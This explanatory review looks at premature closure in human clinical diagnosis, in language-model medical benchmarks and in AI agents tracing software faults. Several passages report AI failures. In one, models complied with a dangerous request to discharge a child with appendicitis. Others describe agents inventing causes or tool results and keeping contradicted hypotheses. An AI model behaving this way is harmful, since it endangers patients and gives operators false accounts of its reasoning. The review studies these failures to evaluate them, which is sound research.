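Premature closure could explain the faster reading, but Al Essa and colleagues concede that confirmation bias could too. A student who is looking only for signs of prostate cancer can also skim. The instructions may have made the effect larger, since they told students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and said that "the first impression is often correct". The students also found the cases very hard, scoring only 0.27 even without a misleading detail. The experiment gives good evidence that an early false lead can make hurried novices read faster, but much weaker evidence about experts with time to think.

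### Changing diagnosis without testing any

Considering more explanations is a remedy for stopping too early, but Rudolph's study of anaesthetists shows why it can fail. She observed 39 advanced trainees in a simulated operating room, where the patient was a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Her oxygen level began to fall because mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube. Asthma, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could each have explained the trouble at first glance, but only the blocked tube was consistent with all the evidence. Treating anything else brought no lasting improvement.

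Rudolph identified four patterns from the trainees' words and actions. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) gives the counts. In the table, "steps" means the number of different treatments or tests a trainee carried out for a diagnosis.

| Pattern | Trainees | Solved the problem | Diagnoses considered | Steps per diagnosis | Times the favourite came up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
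| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The stalled trainees hardly formed a diagnosis. The fixated ones kept returning to a favourite diagnosis, often repeating the same treatment. The largest group went from one plausible diagnosis to another without testing any properly, which Rudolph calls diagnostic vagabonding. None of these 17 trainees cleared the tube, although they considered more diagnoses than the nine adaptive ones. The adaptive trainees carried out more than twice as many steps for each diagnosis, so they had grounds for ruling some out.

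An engineer can do the same thing during an outage by glancing at the release log, the query count and the traffic graph without investigating any possible cause far enough to reject it. The engineer would have a long list of ideas but no diagnosis, and would look thorough if judged by the number of hypotheses.

Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007), in *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, built a mathematical model in which one mechanism produces both failures. The simulated doctor has a leading diagnosis with a plausibility P between 0 and 1. The weight w that the doctor gives to new evidence falls as P rises:

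w = (1 − P)^k

The evidence c also runs from 0, entirely against the diagnosis, to 1, entirely for it. The doctor perceives it as

perceived support = w × c + (1 − w)

and P moves gradually towards that value. The number k sets how strongly confidence blunts the evidence. Suppose that P is 0.5 and a test result counts slightly against the diagnosis, with c at 0.4. If k is 1, then w is 0.5 and the perceived support is 0.70, so the doctor becomes more confident after an unfavourable result. If k is 0.5, the perceived support is 0.58. If k is 0.15, it is 0.46, and the doctor becomes a little less confident.

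Meanwhile, an alternative diagnosis slowly gains plausibility and replaces the leading one if it becomes more plausible. The researchers ran the model with three wrong diagnoses, followed by the right one and then more wrong ones. With k at 1, the simulated doctor never gave up the first diagnosis. With k at 0.15, the doctor reached the right diagnosis but abandoned it before enough results had arrived to confirm it. With k at 0.5, the doctor found the right diagnosis and kept it. Some stubbornness therefore helps, because it gives the evidence time to arrive. Acting faster can substitute for stubbornness. When the researchers sped up the tests and treatments, even the doctor with k at 0.15 kept the right diagnosis.

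The researchers designed the model to reproduce Rudolph's patterns, so its success shows that the explanation is coherent, not that the trainees thought this way. Her categories came from the same 39 sessions they describe, and all the sessions used one scenario, so the proportions could be quite different with another fault. The sessions do show that skilled people can fail by abandoning an explanation too soon as well as by keeping it too long. Morrison and colleagues warn that training people to avoid fixation might produce more vagabonding.

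### Bias or missing knowledge?

Researchers disagree about why people settle on wrong diagnoses and how to prevent this. One side blames biases in thinking. Its best-known advocate, the emergency physician Pat Croskerry, holds that many misdiagnoses come from recognisable and often preventable errors of thought. On this view, doctors should learn what the biases are, notice when they are at risk, and use checklists or fixed rules that make them pause and ask what else could be wrong. APSF's *Recognizing and Combating Cognitive Bias in Anesthesiology* similarly advises anaesthetists to rule out the worst case, remember that a first assumption may be wrong, and conclude that a reading is faulty only after considering every other explanation.

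The other side blames missing knowledge. Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, object that much of the evidence for bias comes from psychology students answering questions that require no expertise. They conclude that teaching doctors to recognise biases does little to reduce errors, while exercises that help doctors reorganise what they know bring small but consistent gains. Norman had already argued in his editorial that reviewers reverse cause and effect when they blame a wrong diagnosis on the doctor's failure to order the right test. In his view, the doctor was already thinking of the wrong disease and therefore didn't order the test.

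Suppose the shop's engineer blames the database and never checks the disk. The engineer may know that a disk can slow down without producing errors but have stopped before thinking of it, or may never have heard of such a fault. The record of the investigation would look the same in both cases. Asking the engineer to list everything that can make a database slow would help distinguish them, although the fault-tree experiments showed that people do not easily notice what is missing from a list.

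Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, tried to separate these causes. Eighty-eight students each worked through eight computer cases of breathlessness. The software recorded which information they opened, and they explained each diagnosis in writing. They got 304 of the 704 diagnoses wrong. The researchers attributed 24% of the errors to poor skills, such as misreading an electrocardiogram, 16% to missing knowledge and 10% to premature closure. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in Graber and colleagues' cases, perhaps simply because students know less than internists. But Braun and colleagues also suggest that the earlier reviewers had too little information about the doctors' reasoning to detect gaps in knowledge, and so attributed some of them to premature closure. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because Braun and colleagues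 assigned one cause to each error and the earlier team allowed several.

Braun and colleagues also give an argument against missing knowledge as the cause of premature closure. If it were the cause, premature closure should become rarer as doctors learn more, yet it appears to become more prominent with expertise. This argument is weaker than it seems, because as errors from ignorance disappear, premature closure will make up a larger share of the remaining errors even if it happens less often.

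Evidence is mixed on whether experience protects against fixation. In *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992), fixation errors were made by 63% of 30 anaesthetists, a group that included trainees, teaching staff and private practitioners. But *How residents think and make medical decisions* reports that more experienced trainees in surgery and emergency medicine showed less anchoring than junior ones. Rudolph concluded that the trainees she studied failed because of limits in reflection and communication, not weak technical knowledge. Al Essa and colleagues favour lack of knowledge as the explanation, citing their own earlier experiments, in which misleading details had no effect on physicians who knew which findings distinguish similar diseases.

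The simulator trial partly supports both sides. Students who resisted the wrong diagnosis did not score higher on a test of knowledge than those who accepted it. Students who had listed spreading pain as a typical sign of a heart attack were no more likely than others to ask the patient about it. They had the knowledge and didn't use it, as Croskerry's side would expect. However, the test covered only basic facts, such as the typical signs of a heart attack, not how to distinguish a heart attack from an embolism. Students and physicians did about equally well without a misleading diagnosis (92% and 95%), but physicians did far better when given one, so their advantage must have come from something other than recognising a heart attack. It may have been knowledge of embolism, since they asked more questions about it, or experience of family doctors being wrong.

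The two explanations are compatible. A person who knows few alternatives has less reason to keep looking, and a confident person may not call to mind the alternatives they know. The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy. A warning to "consider other causes" only helps people who can think of some, whereas a checklist that names failing disks, missing indexes and network faults gives people both the reminder and the possible causes. The list of possible hypotheses that helped Alaboudi and LaToza's developers so much works the same way. Warnings about particular biases are also hard to act on. If the physicians whom Zwaan and colleagues tested could not agree on the biases in someone else's reasoning, doctors are unlikely to catch them reliably in their own.

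### Does a second look help?

Both sides could accept asking experts to re-examine their first idea as a remedy, because it interrupts premature closure and gives people a chance to use what they know. The most striking figures come from Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013), in *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*. Nine kidney specialists, each with more than ten years' experience, and six trainees in the field diagnosed ten cases based on real patients. After they analysed their first hypotheses, the specialists' accuracy rose from 31.1% to 65.6% and the trainees' from 40% to 70%. Participants changed about a third of their diagnoses, and 96% of those changes replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

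But the participants had more information the second time, which could account for the entire gain. They gave the first diagnosis after reading only the main complaint, the patient's age and sex, and some background. The researchers then gave them instructions for analysing the case along with the remaining data, which were sufficient for the correct diagnosis. An engineer who guesses the cause from "the shop's pages are slow today", and guesses again after seeing the disk's response times, will also improve, whether or not they reflect carefully.

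Bass and colleagues argue that more processing alone does not explain the benefit, because other studies have found that too much analysis can make decisions worse. That argument addresses the effect of thinking longer, but not the effect of learning more about the patient. They acknowledge that they had no control group without a reasoning strategy. A group that saw the same additional data and gave a second diagnosis without such a strategy would have shown how much the analysis contributed. Alternatively, the researchers could have provided all the data at the start and then asked participants to reconsider their diagnosis without new information.

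One comparison in the study does hold the data constant. In half the cases, participants listed possible diagnoses and noted which findings fitted each one, which did not, and which were missing. In the other half, they drew a diagram of the possible causes of the complaint and worked through it. The trainees' odds of a correct final diagnosis were 5.7 times higher with the diagram, though with only six trainees the plausible range is 1.6 to 20. The method made no clear difference to the specialists, who didn't draw the diagram in 70% of the cases that called for one. So the way trainees analyse a case may matter a lot, but for specialists the study can't separate the benefit of reconsidering a diagnosis from the benefit of having more evidence. Even with all the data and no time limit, the specialists got about a third of the cases wrong.

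## Do language models commit too early on medical cases?

Several recent medical studies conclude that language models, like doctors, are prone to premature closure, a term borrowed from research on human diagnostic error. But the studies use the term for different behaviours. In some, the model can't get any more information and must recognise that it can't answer. In others, it can ask for more and must decide when to stop asking.

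### Exam questions without a right answer

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models in three ways. It defines premature closure as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty", which covers answering, advising or complying when it would be safer to ask, abstain, refer the patient to urgent care or refuse.

The first test used 990 multiple-choice questions, about half from US licensing exams and half from African medical schools, with the correct option deleted from 495. The models were told to pick the best answer or to abstain if no option was appropriate. Any pick on an altered question counted as premature closure. The second test used 861 health conversations, some of which lacked information that a physician would need. The third used 191 adversarial queries that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. Language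 models judged the responses in the second and third tests.

The researchers ran each test twice, the second time with a "safety prompt". In this prompt, they told the model to abstain on exam questions unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. For the other tests, they told it to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty rather than speculate. The table gives the percentage of responses that counted as premature closure, first with ordinary instructions and then with the safety prompt.

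| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exam, option removed | 81 → 65 | 78 → 53 | 55 → 48 | 64 → 42 | 75 → 29 |
| African exam, option removed | 82 → 66 | 74 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 68 → 47 | 73 → 34 |
| Health conversations | 25 → 19 | 45 → 38 | 34 → 28 | 21 → 16 | 24 → 16 |
| Adversarial queries | 59 → 51 | 91 → 82 | 77 → 62 | 74 → 54 | 90 → 76 |

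The safety prompt lowered every failure rate, but every model still failed on more than half of the adversarial queries. On the altered exam questions, the average failure rate fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most on these questions, but it also got fewer of the unaltered ones right, so its improvement came partly from being more reluctant to answer. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the unaltered questions.

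A model that picks an option from a bad list isn't ending a search too early, because it has nothing to search. It may also be partly following instructions. Exam questions nearly always have a right answer among the options, and the instructions asked for the best one, so a model could rate all the remaining options as unlikely and still pick the least bad. No doctors took the altered exam, so we don't know how often people would do the same. The fault-tree experiments, in which people neglected causes missing from a list, suggest that they often would.

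The adversarial queries instead test whether a model will follow a dangerous instruction even when it has the right diagnosis. In one, a five-year-old had the classic signs of appendicitis, and the user asked for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis.

Handler and colleagues attribute all these results to one broad tendency to answer, but the models' rankings look more like several separate weaknesses. A single tendency should make the same models do badly on every test. However, Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of the five on the exam questions and the best on the adversarial queries, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best on the exam questions and the second worst on the health conversations. Five models are too few to settle the matter.

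### Vague questions and urgent ones

Physicians labelled 181 of the health conversations as vague but low-risk and 180 as vague and possibly urgent. With ordinary instructions, the models closed prematurely on 73–96% of the low-risk questions, depending on the model, but on only 5–36% of the urgent ones. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but not to missing context when a question seems harmless. That would be a serious weakness in fault diagnosis, where a report such as "the shop's pages are slow today" sounds no more alarming than a question about an occasional hand tremor.

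However, the judges applied a different criterion to each group. A response to a low-risk question failed if the model answered without asking for clarification, while a response to an urgent question failed if the model gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care. A model that never asked anything but always sent patients with alarming symptoms to hospital would fail every low-risk question and pass every urgent one, without noticing missing information in either group. The contrast is good evidence that models recognise emergencies, but it doesn't show that they are better at recognising what they don't know when the stakes are high.

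The instructions also matter. The ordinary prompts told models to give a "clear, direct" response, and even the safety prompt told them to express uncertainty but didn't tell them to ask questions. In one low-risk case, a patient described recurrent hand tremors with little context. Grok 3 at first gave a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice. With the safety prompt, it mentioned the causes briefly, recommended an examination and explained when to seek emergency care. This response was more cautious, but the model still didn't try to find out more. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), which covers psychiatric cases, similarly reports that models often don't request more evidence unless explicitly told to.

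GPT-5.4, which had the lowest rate on the health conversations, was also the main judge and judged its own responses along with the others'. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well, but it also judged its own responses.

### An ulcer behind the pancreatitis

Researchers can see a model stop searching only if the test lets it look for information. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) imitates the oral exams that medical students take. The model questions and examines a simulated patient, gives a provisional diagnosis, orders tests and then gives a final diagnosis.

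One patient was a 28-year-old man with sudden, severe pain in his upper abdomen. After the interview and examination, the model rated its confidence in pancreatitis, an inflamed pancreas, at 0.7 and in an ulcer at 0.2. It wrote that an ultrasound was also indicated, but ordered only blood tests. Two pancreatic enzymes were very high, and the model diagnosed pancreatitis with a confidence of 1.0. The man did have pancreatitis, but it was caused by an ulcer in the first part of his intestine, which had blocked the opening through which the pancreas drains. The model never investigated the possibility of an ulcer.

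This is satisfaction of search, and it resembles an engineer stopping at "the orders database is slow". The evidence confirmed the diagnosis so well that the model had no obvious reason to continue. It would have found the ulcer only by asking why a healthy young man had pancreatitis.

Chiu and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures. It attributed 348 to unsuitable hypotheses, 291 to premature closure, 90 to inadequate tests and 9 to errors in diagnostic codes. By this count, models more often pursued the wrong idea from the start than stopped too soon with a good one. In one case, a model based its questions and tests on the hypothesis that a four-week-old baby who was feeding poorly had heart failure. The model had framed the problem wrongly, and waiting longer to commit to a diagnosis would not necessarily have fixed that.

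The best of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 35% of the cases right in the interactive exam and 69% when it received all the information at the start. The real gap is probably smaller, because the interactive exam gave credit for a correct diagnosis only if the model had also ordered a test that supported it, and the other condition had no such rule.

### Three rounds of questions about blood cancer

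OncoRounds is a larger test of how models look for information. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult cases, nearly all of them blood cancers. A haematologist wrote the cases from scratch so that the models could not have seen them in training. Each case has three rounds: a first visit, a hospital stay, and a final stage when detailed genetic results are available. In each round, the model requests one piece of information at a time until it chooses to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

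| Round | Average requests | Available information obtained | Diagnosis correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 7.5 | 57% | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| Hospital stay | 4.2 | 57% | 45% | 49% | 7% |
| Final stage | 1.8 | 26% | 42% | 47% | 12% |

Some models stopped too soon. A 78-year-old man arrived in septic shock, a collapse of the circulation caused by infection, after becoming increasingly fatigued. Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed pneumonia without requesting any tests. A blood count would have shown that he also had leukaemia.

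The steep fall in requests in the final round is harder to interpret, because the benchmark opened that round with a message that it was the final one and that the model should "provide definitive diagnosis and treatment plan". Some models interpreted this as an instruction to stop making requests, although requests were still allowed. A summary of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on one case reads "So it seems I can't request. I must solve." The model then based its treatment plan on a genetic mutation that no result had shown. The test it had decided not to request would have revealed a different mutation. In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking listed a chromosome report as something it still needed, but answered without it for the same reason. Both models had identified missing information, so a more neutral message might have led them to keep making requests.

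Braitsch and colleagues also report that models rarely recovered from a bad start, which they call anchoring. Of 323 first diagnoses that were not fully correct, 212 (66%) were still not fully correct in the final round. But many of these diagnoses were in the right area and just not precise enough. Of the 323, 216 were partly correct to begin with, which usually meant the right family of disease without an important detail. Only 73 of all final-round diagnoses were wrong, so at least 139 of the 212 must have ended up partly correct.

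Precision also became harder to achieve because the correct answer grew more specific from round to round. In one case, the correct answer in the first round was myelodysplastic syndrome, a disorder of the bone marrow that can turn into leukaemia. By the final round, it was a particular type of relapsed leukaemia, with its chromosome pattern and risk category. Of the 29 models that were right at first, 26 lost full credit by the end. Several of them had changed their diagnosis to leukaemia, as the evidence required, but left out part of the classification. That error isn't anchoring, because an anchored model would have kept its first diagnosis.

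The benchmark may have encouraged some anchoring by showing models their grades from earlier rounds. In one case, the patient had a rare blood cancer, but Qwen3 Next 80B diagnosed a white blood cell disorder that sometimes follows a transplant. The benchmark graded this as partly correct, so in the next round the model reasoned that its diagnosis was probably right and kept it. An engineer who was told that a theory was partly right might also be slow to give it up.

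Models differed greatly in how often they corrected an imperfect first diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its imperfect diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. The problem therefore isn't a fixed property of language models.

### Does asking for more lead to better answers?

Across the 32 models, the share of available information that a model obtained correlated with its overall score at 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge. But a correlation across models can't separate these explanations, because a more capable model may both ask better questions and interpret the answers better. Its requests would then be a sign of its ability as much as a cause of its success. The number of requests alone is a poor guide to the score. Claude Sonnet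 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B each made just over four per round but scored 65% and 40%.

Braitsch and colleagues also looked for errors in the models' written reasoning. They name stopping at the first plausible finding, anchoring and premature closure as the dominant failures. However, their annotator, Claude Opus 4.6, marked any errors in only 89 of 1,008 reasoning records (8.8%), partly because the researchers left out incomplete investigations and wrong diagnoses, which they measured separately. Some of the labels are also doubtful. For example, the annotator marked MiniMax M2.5 as ending its search too early on a case where it also reported that problems with the benchmark's interface had kept the model from getting the bone marrow results.

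Models that reason better tend to score better. Across the 17 models whose full reasoning the researchers could read, the correlation between reasoning quality and accuracy was 0.56, which is moderate and unlikely to be chance, although the paper's abstract describes reasoning quality as having "decorrelated from accuracy". Well-written reasoning is still a poor guarantee that an answer is right, since 91% of the reasoning records passed a threshold for good clinical reasoning while the average overall score was only 56%.

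*Hx2Dx* (2026) provides better evidence that gathering information is a problem in itself. It tested models on 1,000 interactive cases based on reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models diagnosed the cases significantly more accurately when they had all the evidence in advance, so they had much of the necessary knowledge. Weaker models closed much of the gap with the strongest ones when the right questions were asked.

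Asking questions helps only if they are the right ones. In *CLIMB* (2026), whose simulated patients can have two conditions at once, GPT-5.6 asked more questions than a simple decision tree that always chose the most informative question, but it learned less from each and identified the patient's full set of conditions less often. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) reports that models in the 2024 benchmark MediQ became less accurate when researchers simply prompted them to ask follow-up questions. Counting an agent's queries would therefore be a bad way to judge how thoroughly it had investigated a fault.

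GPT-5.6 is newer than any model in Handler and colleagues' tests or in OncoRounds, but it was tested on a different task. Newer models generally did better within OncoRounds, so today's models may well score higher than the ones it tested, but we can't infer how much higher from results on other tasks.

### Making the model wait

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of early commitment. It turns 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 observations each. The model sees one observation at a time, along with ten possible diagnoses, and after each observation it either waits or gives a final answer.

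Every case has a point, t*, at which the evidence becomes sufficient. If C(t) is the set of diagnoses that still fit after t observations, t* is the first t at which C(t) contains only the correct diagnosis. An answer before t* is premature even if it turns out to be right. In the shop, slow but correct responses from the database might fit either an overloaded database or a slow disk, and the disk's response time would show which. An engineer who blamed the disk before checking its response time would be guessing, even if the disk was at fault. Feng and colleagues kept only cases in which three other language models identified the same t*, so the real cases with the most ambiguous evidence are probably missing.

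The test covered nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families. The smallest, Qwen3-8B, answered too early in 99% of cases and was right in 11%, about the same as guessing at random among ten options. Larger and newer models answered later, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered too early in only 25% of cases.

Letting models reason at length before each decision made them much worse. In the seven models that Feng and colleagues tested this way, early answers rose to between 94% and 99.7% of cases. Qwen3-32B's rate of early answers rose from 35% to nearly 100%, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 14%. Thinking more about the evidence they already had seems to have led the models to justify answering instead of waiting. This suggests that an agent that deliberates longer won't necessarily investigate longer.

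Feng and colleagues then reran the cases in which a model had answered early, this time making it wait until t* to answer. Accuracy in those cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. Because each model is compared with itself, differences in general ability can't explain the gain, as they might in OncoRounds. Some improvement was inevitable, since by definition the models now had enough evidence. The size of the gain shows that they could use that evidence when they had it, and that they had been missing many correct answers by stopping early. The experiment doesn't provide a method for knowing when to stop, because placing t* requires knowing the correct diagnosis.

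This test also leaves out the harm of waiting, since each new observation carries no penalty and the patient never gets worse. Some of the larger models waited too long, either continuing after the evidence was sufficient or never answering at all. *Ask Before You Diagnose* found a similar trade-off in psychiatry. The vast majority of the models' diagnoses came too early when the models had no instructions about abstaining. Adding those instructions led to far fewer early diagnoses, but the models then missed many diagnoses altogether.

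## Which mistakes do agents make when tracing software faults?

In the medical tests, models received findings about one patient, often a few at a time, but an agent tracing a software fault has to search a large store of telemetry. Its trajectory records where it looked and what it did with the results. Lu and colleagues analysed 5,000 trajectories to study why agents fail as well as how often. The trajectories came from a research system that imitates a train-booking website and consists of many small services.

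### What separated successful runs from failed ones

Lu and colleagues tested nine agents on 500 injected faults, each combining the model Qwen3.5-plus with a different harness. They also tested one of the harnesses, ThinkDepth.ai, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all 500 faults. For each fault, the agent named a root-cause service and listed the links in the path along which the fault spread. The researchers worked out the true path from the injection record and the telemetry. With Qwen, the agents named the right service in 43–80% of cases, depending on the harness. ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy was 79% with Qwen and 90% with Sonnet.

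To compare the runs, the researchers recorded how close the agent had come to the root cause along the true path after each round of queries, and whether its next round moved closer, stayed at the same distance, moved away or left the path. They also checked whether the next round followed up the relevant services revealed by the last results. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then labelled the purpose of 92,501 individual queries, such as scanning for symptoms, following a trace or checking a machine's memory. These labels cover the four general-purpose harnesses, whose queries were in a comparable form.

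Suppose an agent investigating the shop looks at checkout and finds that calls to payments are slow. If it queries payments next, it uses that evidence and moves one step closer to the fault, but if it queries advertising, it ignores the evidence and leaves the path.

In successful runs, agents more often re-queried services on the path before moving on. In failed runs, they kept leaving the path and returning to it, and more of their queries returned no results. Sonnet followed up at least some of the previous round's evidence in 54% of rounds, compared with 25% for Qwen. Sonnet also checked the resources of a particular service or machine in 83% of its trajectories, compared with 17% for Qwen. Sonnet was much more accurate on resource faults (94% against 75%), but about equally accurate on faults in web requests (87% against 88%). This suggests that Qwen gave some wrong answers because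 it skipped these checks, although the models differ in many other ways.

Failed runs were longer than successful ones, which suggests that agents did not fail mainly by stopping early. With the ThinkDepth.ai harness, Sonnet averaged 38 rounds when it was wrong and 31 when it was right, and Qwen averaged 51 and 43. Difficulty may explain part of the gap, because faults farther from the symptom take more steps to reach and are harder to find. Qwen's accuracy with this harness fell from 86% for faults two steps from the symptom to 57% for faults five steps away.

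An agent can take many steps and still miss evidence it needs. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested 11 models on recorded incidents and listed the evidence that each diagnosis required. On one of its two applications, the small model Qwen3-8B averaged nearly 16 steps, but 45% of its queries repeated earlier ones and it gathered all the required evidence in only 19% of cases. GPT-5 repeated almost no queries, stopped after fewer than six steps, and gathered all the required evidence in 39% of cases.

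Agents often gave an incomplete causal account even when they named the right service. Lu and colleagues scored the links in each agent's propagation path from 0 to 1, and no agent averaged more than 0.67 in those runs. Switching from Qwen to Sonnet improved accuracy by 11 percentage points but barely changed this score.

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, GPT-5 reached the right diagnosis without all the required evidence in 33% of cases on the same application, which is about half of its correct answers there. The researchers read 100 such trajectories from three models. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing error message or event without tracing it to its source. In 22, it guessed between causes that its evidence could not distinguish, and in the other five it found the cause by a valid route that the benchmark didn't list. Most of these correct diagnoses therefore involved premature closure, and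 an engineer who receives one may still have to find out what to repair.

### Evidence missed, misread or overridden

Two of the researchers read all 154 failed ThinkDepth.ai runs, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen, and identified 12 types of error in three families. The table gives the share of failed runs that contained each type. Many runs contained several.

| Family | Error | Sonnet | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
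| Evidence never gathered | No comparison with normal behaviour | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| | No test of a claimed link between two services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| | No check of a particular component's resources or restarts | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| | No check of whether similar components show the same signal | 2.0% | 25.0% |
| | No closer look at the specific part that failed | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| | No check that the cause came before the symptom | 4.0% | 8.7% |
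| Evidence misread | Silence or missing data taken for health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| | Loudest signal taken for the cause | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| | Wrong side of a call blamed | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Evidence overridden | Early hypothesis kept despite contrary evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| | Cause made up from outside the permitted list | 82.0% | 20.2% |
| | Source of evidence dropped after an error or empty result | 0% | 12.5% |

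A comparison with normal behaviour would show that the shop's advertising errors are routine, but the baseline has to cover a long enough period. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* reports that the false-alarm rate in the Bank data was 97% when the baseline was the previous five minutes, and 4% when it was the whole fault-free period.

A crashed service may write no error messages, so an agent that searches only for errors will miss it. *Cloud-OpsBench* also describes agents that treated missing logs from a failed component as a lack of evidence rather than as a clue.

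The highest anomaly score is also a poor guide to the root cause. In the Bank data, the root cause was among the candidates in 99% of incidents but had the highest score in only 8%.

Agents most often misread which side of a call had failed. When the shop's checkout calls payments and payments is slow to answer, the delay appears in checkout's records. An agent may then blame checkout, although checkout is only waiting for the answer.

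One incident that Lu and colleagues describe closely resembles the shop's. A fault slowed a storage node's disk, and the visible symptom was slow responses from the services that depended on the node. The agent, which used the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, blamed an advertising service that was always noisy and never examined the storage machines. The researchers say the agent "anchors" on the noisy service, but keeping an early hypothesis isn't among the six errors they list for the run. The list includes trusting the loudest signal, making no comparison with normal behaviour and not checking resources. If the agent had compared the advertising service's behaviour with that of an ordinary day, it would have had little reason to suspect the service in the first place.

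The 82% figure for causes from outside the permitted list is harder to interpret because it may partly measure how well a model follows an answer format. The agents had to describe the fault using a fixed set of states, and Sonnet often made up its own, which Lu and colleagues attribute to hallucination. They left this error out of their later comparison because other harnesses imposed different constraints.

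Agents also override evidence in other kinds of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together on long tasks. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it.

Studying only failed runs can't show that these errors cause failure. Norman made the same objection to reviews of doctors' mistakes. Lu and colleagues partly addressed this problem by labeling errors in both successful and failed runs on a second benchmark. Without any added safeguards, failed runs contained an average of 3.3 types of error and successful runs 0.7, and all 11 types compared were more common in failed runs. Hindsight may have widened the gap, because people labeling the errors can tell which runs failed if they know the true fault.

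Newer models misread evidence as well. In *CTBench* (2026), a test on telecom networks, the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5 failed 66 of 126 diagnostic tasks. Codex and a second agent often ran relevant commands and saw useful evidence, but named the wrong mechanism or the wrong part of the network. The benchmark required an exact match, so some answers failed for listing an extra cause or breaking the format.

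### Which errors go with wrong answers?

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, tried to test reasoning separately from searching telemetry. They gave models ready-made alerts and either a map of the system or tools for exploring such a map, and asked for the three likeliest causes. They ran 300 fault cases from two systems on six open models, varying how the work was organised and which kinds of alert were left out, for a total of 48,000 simulated failures. These models are much weaker than today's best. Qwen 3 32B, the most accurate, had the right component and type of fault among its three answers in at most 36% of cases on the smaller system and 9% on the larger.

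The researchers then used GPT-5 to check 3,073 of the trajectories for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. They gave it the true cause but instructed it not to mark a failure just because the model's answer was wrong. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the trajectories and found good agreement.

| Group | Reasoning failures |
|---|---|
| Running the investigation | Keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts; treating imagined tool results as real; speculating at length; repeating plans without progress; miscalculating |
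| Knowledge of diagnosis | Misreading a metric; blaming the component that reported the symptom; blaming one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; naming a cause that came after its effect; claiming unsupported causal links; relying on weak evidence; anchoring; using invalid logic; contradicting itself |

Four failures were most clearly associated with wrong answers: anchoring, repetition without progress, arbitrary choice of evidence, and keeping a contradicted belief. When any one of these was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower than when it was absent, a relative drop of at least 45%. Riddell and colleagues use "anchoring" to mean settling on one hypothesis without exploring alternatives, which is closer to premature closure, while keeping a contradicted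 belief is closer to what other researchers call anchoring.

They may not do more harm than misreading evidence, because the scoring can miss the effect of a misreading. A run counted as correct if any of its three answers was right, so a misreading that affected only the third answer could leave a correct first answer untouched. Runs in which a model blamed the component that reported the symptom were even more likely to count as correct, which the researchers attribute to this scoring. Anchoring usually affects the whole run, so the scoring captures more of its harm.

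Riddell and colleagues found that models were often more accurate without the alerts based on traces. With those alerts, the models concentrated on which service called which and overlooked other relationships, such as which machine a service runs on. An agent with this habit might follow the shop's calls as far as the orders database and miss the storage node beneath it.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) instead examined complete investigations. It applied a list of 14 failure types to 310 trajectories from ITBench, a benchmark for IT operations. In the table, recall is the average share of the true causes that the agent found.

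| Model | Recall | Failure types per failed run | Characteristic problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | Accepts a diagnosis without checking it properly |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | Stops too soon or doesn't recognise when to stop |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | Loses track of earlier steps and alerts |

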